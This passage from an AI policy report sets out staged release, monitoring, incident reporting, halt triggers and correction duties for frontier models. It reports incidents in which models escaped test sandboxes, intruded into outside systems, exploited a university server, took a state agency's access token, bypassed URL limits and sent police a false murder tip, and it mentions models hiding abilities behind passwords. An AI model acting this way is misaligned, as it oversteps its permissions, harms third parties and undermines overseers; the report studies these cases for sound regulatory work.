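4. Showing and finding compliance. The developer runs the experiments and argues that the results meet the requirements. The agency has full access to the model, watches some experiments and repeats a sample, ideally one that the developer cannot predict. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited setting. On approval, it receives a document that states exactly where and how it may deploy the model. Any other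 deployment is illegal.
5. After deployment. The agency and developer retest the model as new techniques appear, the developer reports incidents, and inspectors check that it is following the terms. The agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

The forecasts in the second phase are a clever feature because developers have reason to make them accurate. A developer that predicts too little faces a pause, and one that predicts too much has to pay for security it doesn't need. Inaccurate forecasts are also an early sign to the agency that nobody understands the model well.

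Aviation shows how specific the requirements can be. A twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet after take-off, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard code. *Certified Safe* warns against copying this precision too soon, because a long list of narrow requirements can look like proof of safety even when it misses something important.

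The proposal lists 13 challenges to its own scheme and grades most of them by how much work they need. It considers five to be deep, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work:

- A company might deploy an uncertified model, either secretly inside the firm or by substituting it for the certified one. A developer can even train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password.
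- Regulators may be unable to write a complete list of requirements, because they don't know all the threats, tend to expect harms like those of the past, and may miss failures that combine several threats.
- Existing tests may be too unreliable to show that a model meets the requirements.
- The compute threshold becomes a worse filter as training methods improve.
- The burden of regulation might cost the United States its lead in AI.

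It finds four others too uncertain to grade either way: false test results, neglect of required safeguards, the difficulty of quantifying risk, and the difficulty of hiring enough experts. It treats secret large-scale training, the number of firms, and the burden on small companies as lesser concerns. It does not grade the last challenge, that another kind of regulation might work better.

The optimism about numbers looks dated now that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations is growing so fast. Like any single approval, the scheme also relies almost entirely on evidence gathered before outside use. But stages would be easy to add in its fourth phase, because approval covers a stated setting. The agency could first certify a model for use by 20 organisations, then amend the certificate as evidence arrives. A staging law could include the forecasts, secret retests and amendable certificate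 without requiring a licence to begin training.

### From 20 organisations to 2,000

A condition for the hypothetical model's move from stage 1 to stage 2 could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Twenty organisations have used the same version of the model for at least 1 million sessions over at least 30 days, none of them with more than a tenth of the sessions. Access has then stayed at that level for ten more days to allow for late reports.
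2. The developer has found no severe incident. Stage 2 may have up to 333,000 sessions a day if there was no moderately serious incident either, 320,000 after one, and 240,000 after two. After three or more, the developer must extend stage 1.
3. Paid attackers have run 200 harmful sessions without warning the developer's monitoring team, which has caught at least 120.
4. Outside testers have examined the exact version due for release, with the tools that stage 2 allows, and have included tests that the developer has never seen.
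5. Two outside teams have spent ten days attacking the safeguards. With ordinary access, they completed no more than 2% of a secret set of highly sensitive requests. The developer has fixed any method that worked repeatedly, and the teams have failed to make it work again.
6. The developer has filed a safety case for each severe harm, stating its assumptions and what evidence would prove them wrong. An independent reviewer has filed objections, and the developer has answered them.
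7. In an unannounced drill, the developer has cut off every stage 1 user within ten minutes.

The traffic limits in the second item come from the earlier formula, allowing 30 moderately serious incidents before a ten-day correction takes effect. The formula assumes that the developer detects half of all incidents, which the third item checks. If the team catches 120 of 200 harmful sessions, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 54%, although real offenders may be harder to catch than paid testers. A developer that narrowly misses a target gets a smaller stage 2 instead of a refusal, so it has less reason to hide an incident.

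The sixth item is the hardest to judge and the most important for severe harms. The regulator should not treat good results on the other items as a substitute.

The regulator would review the file during the ten-day wait and decide by day 40. It could extend that deadline once, by ten days, but would have to give its reasons. If it still had not decided, the outcome would depend on the fourth item. Stage 2 would open if the testers had found no new ability to cause severe harm. If they had found one, the model would remain in stage 1, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision. Using the extension at all four steps to full access would lengthen the release from 172 days to 212, which is about as long as the lead over open-weight models in cybersecurity is likely to last.

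## Watching a stage and reporting incidents

Most of these release conditions depend on the developer noticing what goes wrong during a stage. The traffic limits assume that the developer detects half of all incidents. If it detects only a tenth, the same clean record justifies a fifth as much use.

### What the developer has to notice

A stage can reveal five kinds of event, and no single method of monitoring catches them all.

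- A misuse attempt is a request for harmful help, such as breaking into a bank, whether or not the model complies.
- A safeguard failure occurs when a forbidden request gets past the filters and the model's training.
- An unintended action is something the model does that nobody asked for, such as publishing a customer's files. A filter that looks for malicious requests will miss it, because the request was innocent.
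- A near miss is harm that a safeguard, or just luck, prevented.
- Some harm happens outside the developer's view. The developer may hold the text of a fraudulent email without knowing that anyone lost money, while the victim knows about the money but not about the model.

Some automatic checks run while the model is working and can stop it. Anthropic built one after its models broke into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the check looks for a model probing or escaping its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other checks search stored transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did. They run too late to prevent what they find, but they can look for problems nobody had thought of while the model was working.

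A search can miss transcripts it should have covered. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe.

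False alarms are another difficulty. In stage 2 of the hypothetical model, reviewers read about 333 flagged sessions a day. If a moderately serious incident occurs once in a million sessions and the automatic checks catch half, reviewers will see a real incident about every six days, or once in 2,000 flags. After dismissing so many false alarms, they may well dismiss a real one. Anthropic found a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Automated monitors had flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and those environments stayed in use.

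### What privacy hides

Monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff, read what customers type. Hospitals, banks and law firms may be unable to accept that, yet they are the kind of organisation most likely to pass verification for stage 2. Some customers want zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers after the session. Automatic checks can still run during a session, but nobody can search it later, so an attacker who spreads a task over twenty harmless-looking sessions is much harder to catch.

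Suppose that 40% of stage 2 sessions run under zero-retention contracts, and that the developer detects 20% of incidents in those sessions and 60% in the rest. Its overall detection rate is then 44%, below the 50% used to set the traffic limits. A regulator could exclude zero-retention customers from the early stages or give their sessions less weight as evidence. A compromise would be to store encrypted transcripts for a fixed period, open one only after an alarm or a complaint, and record who opened it. Developers can also have a model summarise many transcripts and then summarise the summaries, so that staff read fewer private conversations, though a summary may omit important details.

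### Reports from outside

Outsiders can find problems that a developer misses. In the AISI hacking test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use. A fraud victim could probably supply only the first two. Professional testers could supply more, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation for reporting. A staging law should let people report an event without classifying it. It should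 also forbid developers from dropping a tester or closing a researcher's account over a good-faith report.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic described the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic had told Haiku, a model it already sold to businesses, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not ban filling in and sending forms.

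One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe the killer. It submitted the form without a name or contact details. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, 81 in total. If the law had required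 Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of finding the tip, they would have known only six days sooner.

Anthropic disclosed other incidents, which Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes at length. Claude had submitted forms it should not have on two public tests of AI agents and during internal use. When a public tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Mythos 5 needed data that a state agency sold, so it obtained an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses to block certain attacks, and several models used link-shortening services to get around the limit. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, a test model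 had submitted visa applications.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the summer's intrusions. That seems fair, but the false tip did no harm partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control, so it was a near miss. The company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

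The delay happened mainly because Anthropic had concentrated its reviews on cybersecurity tests. For most other evaluations, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since widened those reviews and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report in testing. This is weak evidence that the tool will catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

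Rules for internal use therefore have to cover more than unreleased frontier models. Haiku was already on sale, and the task had nothing to do with hacking. The task was risky because the model could act on live websites without a person's approval. A law could require real-time monitoring whenever a developer's own models can do this, and a review of every such transcript within seven days. It should also make developers keep the records for at least six months, since under a 30-day limit the false tip would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. Privacy is less of an obstacle here, because most of the data belongs to the developer.

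### How soon a developer must report

Existing laws set reporting deadlines that run from when a developer learns of an incident, but they define incidents differently. California's definitions are in the text published by the law firm Sidley. Two bills in the House of Representatives would add federal deadlines: *The Frontier Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, whose terms PYMNTS summarises. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act of July 2026, which is separate from his September bill, would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

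| Law or bill | Deadline | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Largely the same events as California |
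| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the code of practice, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In the same order: serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Frontier Act (bill) | 72 hours | Includes unauthorised access to weights, loss of control and deception of the developer, even without harm |
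| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight |
| Warner's July bill | None, because reporting is voluntary | AI safety incidents |

The false murder tip probably meets none of the definitions already in law. California's definition would probably not cover even the summer's intrusions, because nobody was hurt, but the EU's category of cybersecurity breaches might. The White House responded to the October disclosures by requiring companies to notify the government of security incidents and correct them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

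Short reporting deadlines also do little to speed up detection, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents. A staging law should set a deadline for reviewing transcripts as well as one for reporting any incidents found.

### Too few reports or too many

In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They did not estimate how many incidents went undisclosed. Anthropic's record is better evidence that companies fail to find incidents than that they hide them. Anthropic began its July search only after OpenAI disclosed a breach, and it found the fourth intrusion only because it was preparing for an outside review.

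California's first annual report on critical safety incidents may eventually provide useful figures. It is due from the Office of Emergency Services on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the public cannot obtain the individual incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check whether a company reported everything it should have.

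A broad definition of a reportable incident could produce too many reports. In the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, a self-described non-lawyer interprets the Frontier Act bill as making every escape from a test sandbox reportable. Developers run such tests many thousands of times, so officials could be busy reviewing contained escapes while a serious report waits. Contained escapes are still useful evidence of what a model might do outside the sandbox. The law could require developers to report each serious incident immediately and to submit a weekly count of near misses, with a few examples of each type.

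Developers may also report more if a report cannot lead to a fine. Anthropic published its findings and then faced a new federal mandate and criticism from the police, while a rival that never searched its logs would have faced neither. US aviation offers some evidence that protecting people who report works. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days. The programme receives tens of thousands of reports a year, though that total doesn't show how many events go unreported.

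The argument against protecting companies that report incidents is that a careless one could escape punishment by confessing. The White House task force that issued the October mandate takes the stricter view, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But penalties for failing to report an incident deter only companies that expect someone to discover it.

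No AI reporting law has run long enough to settle this. A sensible starting point would be to exempt developers from fines for faults they did not know about, if they report them promptly on discovery, but to penalise late or false reports and failure to monitor. This exemption should not affect victims' claims for damages or the regulator's power to halt a stage. Developers should be able to report an incident before they have all the facts. The sponsor's statement on the AI Incident Reporting Act, copied by Capitol Releases, describes an initial report followed by supplements.

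### When stage 2 must halt

A regulator should fix the triggers for a halt before the stage begins, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency. For the hypothetical model, any of these events would suspend the affected function, or the whole model if the developer cannot isolate the cause:

1. The model causes one severe harm, or only luck prevents it.
2. The developer detects six moderately serious incidents within a ten-day period, involving at least three organisations. If they all come from one or two organisations, it suspends those instead.
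3. Outside testers confirm a repeatable way to get severely harmful help past the safeguards, and the developer does not block it within 24 hours.
4. The monitoring team catches fewer than half of 100 harmful sessions that paid attackers run during a ten-day period.

The threshold of six is a compromise between flagging an acceptable model and missing a faulty one. Suppose an acceptable model causes one moderately serious incident per million sessions and a faulty one causes nine. At stage 2 traffic, the faulty model would cause 30 in ten days, the most the example law tolerates. If incidents occur independently and the developer detects half of them, different thresholds would have these effects.

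| Detected incidents that trigger a halt | Chance of halting the acceptable model during stage 2 | Chance of halting the faulty model within ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 4% | 99.7% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 12% |

With a threshold of two, the developer would probably have to halt the acceptable model three or four times. If each halt lasted ten days, the 60-day stage would take 90 to 100 days, and 2,000 organisations would repeatedly lose access to a tool that was working as well as expected. Developers would also have more reason to classify incidents as minor. With a threshold of 20, the faulty model would have about a 45% chance of completing the stage without a halt, and would cause about 180 incidents in that time.

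With a threshold of six detected incidents, the faulty model would run for about four days and cause about 12 incidents before the halt. If the developer detected only a quarter of incidents, the model would cause about 24 before the halt. The fourth trigger therefore tests the monitoring throughout the stage.

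## Requiring corrections when something goes wrong

A halt limits the damage while the developer finds out what went wrong. The law then has to specify what the developer must change, how quickly, and how to show that the change worked. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) still give the fullest account of the options, but they wrote it as advice to companies, so a statute would have to turn that advice into legal duties.

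### What a developer can change

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups.

- **Users.** The developer can block people or groups. It can also keep an allowlist, a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- **Frequency.** It can cap the number of prompts, of users, of applications built on the model, or of calls that the model makes to other software.
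- **Capabilities and features.** It can filter answers that look like malware or a virus's genome, stop customers from fine-tuning, limit how far the model may set its own goals, or shorten its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once).
- **Uses.** It can ban high-stakes uses, offer only narrow versions of the model, or cut it off from the web and other tools.
- **Shutdown.** It can take the model off the market, cut power to the servers that run it, or destroy the model altogether. It can also promise not to bring the model back until an independent review approves.

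The right correction depends on the harm. A filter suits dangerous biological designs because a single answer could cause the harm. A rate limit suits disinformation, which depends on volume. Developers can also combine corrections, for instance by letting outside auditors fine-tune the full model after removing fine-tuning for everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual way to retrain a model, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, steers it away from dangerous answers but does not remove the underlying ability. A regulator that orders a developer to remove an ability should therefore have testers try to bring it back.

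In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. Customers' AI agents, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, now work well. Some people use them to destabilise a small country's government, and others to steal secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits. The model never changed, so a law requiring review only of new models would not have covered the higher limit that led to the misuse. The law should therefore treat raising a rate limit as widening access.

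### Preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery

The paper sets out four steps for using these corrections. In preparation, the developer lists the threats it expects, sets thresholds for acting on them, and decides who may act. For example, evidence that someone had used the model to design a new pathogen would trigger an emergency meeting. The developer would then keep only safety-critical customers on the model and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had repaired the model.

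Another scenario shows why the authority to shut a model down matters. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions, because one running copy is hijacking the others to get more computing power. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential users. By five, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without asking anyone, as the company's plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare such arrangements to the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line. They let each company decide how to divide authority, but a law could at least require companies to have someone on duty at all hours with the power to shut the model down.

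Staff review the alarms from monitoring to separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests. Execution then has two parts. Containment stops the harm from spreading, for instance by closing an account, and remediation fixes the cause. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed for that incident, but remediation can still prevent another. The developer also warns the government and any other companies whose models may have the same fault.

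During recovery, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, and decides whether to restore access. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of failing catastrophically. If no repair is good enough, the developer retires the model. The developer also works out why its earlier tests missed the problem.

### Why companies hesitate to withdraw a model

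A company that withdraws a model breaks the products its customers have built on it. It loses income during the outage, some customers leave for good, and others may sue if their contracts guarantee a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to write emergency exceptions into their contracts. Without them, a company could face contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model.

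Competition makes companies more reluctant to withdraw a model. Rivals may keep selling models with the same fault, and open models may soon offer the same ability, which makes withdrawal look pointless as well as expensive. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that companies under pressure will play down risks before release and then rely too much on correcting them afterwards.

Companies have quickly withdrawn models that few customers depended on. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because its output included made-up facts. Few customers had time to come to depend on either model, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year.

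A legal duty would remove some of these obstacles. It could override promises of uninterrupted service, and it would apply to rivals too. Applying it to rivals would help only if the regulator checked their models for the same fault as soon as one company reported it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest copying the clubs in which shipowners pool large losses. AI companies could pay into a fund that compensated any member forced to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop members from being careless at the others' expense, perhaps including one that denied payment to any company that had ignored warnings.

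### A ladder of legal duties

The table turns the toolkit into duties for the hypothetical model in stage 2. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Correction | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | What users get | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Good evidence of serious misuse | 1 hour | Developer | Reasons, and an answer to any appeal within 5 days | A successful appeal, or a check that linked accounts are also closed |
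| Limit the rate of use | A rise in incidents with no known cause | 4 hours | Developer | Immediate notice, and exemptions for urgent services | A known cause and a tested repair |
| Switch off a function | A halt trigger traced to that function | 4 hours | Developer, or the regulator if it delays | Notice, a substitute where one exists, and a refund | Targeted tests, then a clean trial period |
| Return to stage 1 | A fault that appeared only when access widened | 24 hours | Regulator, on the developer's proposal | A fallback and a refund | The same proof, plus the original release condition |
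| Suspend the model | A halt trigger with no isolated cause | 1 hour | Developer or regulator | A fallback for urgent services, and a refund | The same proof, plus an independent review |
| Withdraw the model | No adequate repair after 90 days of suspension | 30 days | Regulator, after a hearing | Help in moving to another system | Confirmation that no copy still runs, including at partner companies |

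The deadlines in the table are for containment. They should run from when staff or automatic checks have reasonable evidence of a problem, because starting the clock at a manager's confirmation would reward managers for confirming slowly. An hour is realistic for a suspension, since the developer has already shown in a drill that it can cut off every stage 1 user within ten minutes.

Repair should have a separate time limit from containment. The traffic limits for the hypothetical model are based on a correction taking ten days in all, so a developer that needs longer should report to the regulator, and access should stay restricted until the repair is finished. The law should punish late containment much more severely than slow repair, because a developer facing a heavy fine on day 11 has a reason to declare a bad repair finished.

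The developer should use the least disruptive correction that contains the harm. If the faulty function accounts for a tenth of stage 2 traffic, switching it off affects about 33,000 sessions a day instead of all 333,000. A developer is also more likely to act early if it loses less by acting. But when nobody knows the cause, a limited correction may not contain the harm, so the developer should have to show that it has isolated the fault before relying on one.

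Blocked users need a quick appeal because honest security researchers can look like attackers. If the suspected misuse could cause severe harm, access should stay blocked until the appeal is decided.

The last step depends on people outside the company. Cloud providers and business partners sometimes hold a model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require them to follow the developer's corrections. A statute could impose the same duty directly. Large cloud providers could also help identify who was running a harmful model and cut it off.

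### When hospitals depend on the model

Suppose a hospital first uses a model to summarise patients' records. Months later, it connects the model to its appointment system and doesn't replace two administrators who leave. If the developer then withdraws the model because it helps criminals write malware, the hospital has to delay treatment because of a fault that didn't affect its own use of the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutdowns in some industries could lead to deaths, and that the problem will grow as more organisations adopt the models for more sensitive work.

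An allowlist can reduce this damage at modest risk. Suppose hospitals, utilities and emergency services account for 5% of stage 2 traffic. The faulty model in the earlier halt example would cause 30 incidents during a ten-day repair if everyone kept access, but only about 1.5 if just these services did. This estimate assumes that these services are as likely as other users to encounter the fault. It would therefore be too high for deliberate misuse and too low for a fault in reading medical records.

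The allowlist can fail, though. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a stronger one. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but cuts off everyone because it decides the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

Hospitals therefore need a fallback: an earlier model, ordinary software, or people who can still do the work. An earlier model is usually the most convenient, but it may have the same fault. In the scenario about hijacked computing power, the company will not restore any earlier model until it has tested all of them for the same behaviour. Smaller changes can also cause failures. If the developer shortens the context window, every prompt longer than the new limit stops working. For a few tasks, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the decision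 to launch nuclear weapons, where it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start.

Fallbacks are easiest to arrange in Stage 2, because most organisations still have the system they used before. A law could require any organisation that connects the model to an urgent service to keep its old system for the whole stage. It could also require the organisation to run on that system for a full day before the stage ends, since an untested written plan is of little use in an emergency.

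Advance notice helps when it is safe to wait. A developer that retires a model can give months of warning, and one that plans to restrict a function can usually give days. In an emergency there may be no warning, but the order in which the developer contacts customers still matters. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first, while an email and a public announcement are enough for individual subscribers. Compensation could also differ by customer, with credits for individuals and payment for business losses where the contract provides it.

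### What Congress has proposed

The most detailed American proposal for compulsory corrections is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced it with Trahan and four other members, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add language on containing models. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

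For routine corrections, the bill relies on independent verification organisations, auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The auditor would report at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. The developer would then have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or planned, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of the auditor's report, the developer would have to send the department its safety framework and a summary of the main findings, including the auditor's opinion of the planned corrections. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the auditor would have to report it within seven days, and the developer's response would reach the department within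 another 21 days.

All of these deadlines are for paperwork. A developer could reply on day 14 that it intended to repair the fault next year. The auditor could call that inadequate, and the department could order another assessment, but the bill sets no date for completing the repair. The bill does require the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a passage about licensing auditors, so it may not bind developers.

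The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could also be limited to the period when a particular safeguard was missing. It would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the original's answers, so a developer could not escape it by distilling the model.

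The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not repeat it on the same facts. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

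### Appeals and penalties

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also conduct the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

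Leaving an order in force for 45 days without a judge's review is defensible when dozens of lives are at risk, but it would be far too long for a moderately serious fault, since the hypothetical model's whole second stage lasts 60 days. A law that allowed orders for lesser faults should let someone outside the department hear the appeal within about a week.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met the criteria stated in it, or once the risk was no longer imminent, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Stating the criteria in the order is a good rule, because the developer can start work on meeting them from the first day. Customers would get much less protection, because the emergency provisions include no hearing, refund or fallback for them. A hospital, for example, would have to rely on the Secretary to exempt it.

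Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for a single violation would be about 7% of its daily revenue. Such a company might well prefer to pay the fine and treat it as a business expense, which is harder to do with a prison sentence.

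The bill would also restrain the government by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law in June, forcing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on that ground would have required a stated basis, an expiry date and a route to a hearing. But officials could try to avoid the procedure by justifying a restriction on some other ground.

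### The gap below catastrophe

*Congress moves at tech pace* observes that, under the bill, the government would learn about many incidents, including harmless ones, but could act only on large ones, because an emergency order requires the prospect of a disaster. This is the bill's greatest weakness. If the hypothetical model caused six moderately serious incidents in ten days, the halt rule proposed earlier would switch off the faulty function, but under this bill the Secretary could not do so unless the incidents pointed to something much worse.

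Trahan's November 2026 revisions would allow specific corrective orders. These would be most useful for faults like this one, if the power covers harms short of catastrophe and each order sets a deadline for completing the repair. Representative Ted Lieu's shutdown bill and a Senate draft on blocking unsafe models concern the most severe measures, where the July bill is already strongest.

Another doubt is whether the office implementing the FRONTIER Act would have enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line among its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules, and would license the auditors and receive the incident reports. The Secretary would have to consult the same official before finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic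 risk. Without staff, the office could receive reports but could hardly judge whether a developer had repaired a model.

States could fill only part of the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The audit category includes any approval required before release, so a state probably could not run a staged-release scheme for catastrophic risks. The bill does not list a duty to correct faults, so a state might be able to order a correction but not demand the test results that would prove it had worked. States would have more freedom to address ordinary harms such as fraud, which fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

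### Proving that the correction worked

Counting incidents after a repair is the most obvious form of proof, and for rare faults it is very slow. The fault in the earlier example does harm once in 5 million sessions, or 0.2 times per million. Suppose that the regulator wants proof that a repair has cut this to 0.05 per million. By the rule of three, the number of clean sessions needed is

n = 3 ÷ 0.05 per million = 60 million

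At stage 2 traffic, the proof would take 180 days, three times as long as the stage itself.

| Rate to rule out, per million sessions | Incidents a month at general access | Clean sessions needed | Days at stage 2 traffic | Days if the developer detects half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3 million | 9 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 15 million | 45 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 60 million | 180 | 360 |

General access would supply 60 million sessions in four and a half days. But if the repair had failed, those sessions would expose the public to about 12 of the incidents that the proof is meant to prevent.

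Targeted testing is much faster because it leaves out the sessions in which the fault could not occur. Suppose the developer finds that the model does harm only when a customer gives it an ambiguous instruction to delete files. Such instructions occur in ten sessions per million, and the model makes the harmful choice in 2% of them, which gives the observed rate of 0.2 per million. To lower the rate to 0.05 per million, the repair has to cut that 2% to 0.5%. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 tests without a failure to show this. A developer could run those in a day, and testers who watch every run are unlikely to miss a failure.

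The testers should first run the same 600 tests on the unrepaired model, which will probably fail about 12 of them. If it passes them all, the tests do not reproduce the fault and cannot show whether the repair worked. The testers should also hide some of the test cases from the engineers who make the repair. Otherwise, the developer might train the model to handle the instructions in the tests while it still mishandles others.

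This method depends on having found the right cause. If a tenth of the incidents had another cause, the repair would not prevent them, and they would continue at 0.02 per million. Incidents from the identified cause would then have to stay below 0.03 per million to meet the target, which would raise the number of clean tests required from 600 to 1,000. If ambiguous instructions were twice as common as the developer thought, twice as many tests would be needed. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, as it may in testing before release.

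The regulator should therefore also require some ordinary use. After the tests, the developer could restore the function to stage 2 users for ten days. If every fault were detected, 3.3 million sessions without one would rule out a fault rate above 0.9 per million. That limit is far too high to confirm the repair of a rare fault, but the ten days of use would reveal whether the repair had broken something else, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the things to check. A developer that retrained the model should also repeat the safety tests that the model passed before the stage began.

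The tests and the trial period are not enough for harms so severe that even one more incident would be intolerable. In those cases, an independent reviewer should also examine why the repair ought to work and what would contain the harm if it didn't. Filters and access limits should stay in place even if retraining seems to have solved the problem.

Later updates can undo a repair. The developer should keep the 600 tests and run them on every new version for as long as the model is in use. A failure should restart the time limit for containment.

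## What medicines regulation shows about early access with later duties

No government has run a full staged-release scheme for AI, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other industries. Medicines offer one of the longest records. In the United States, a new drug is given to more people in stages, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the largest stage. The FDA also lets companies sell some drugs early, on condition that they prove the benefit later.

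### Trial phases and the 30-day rule

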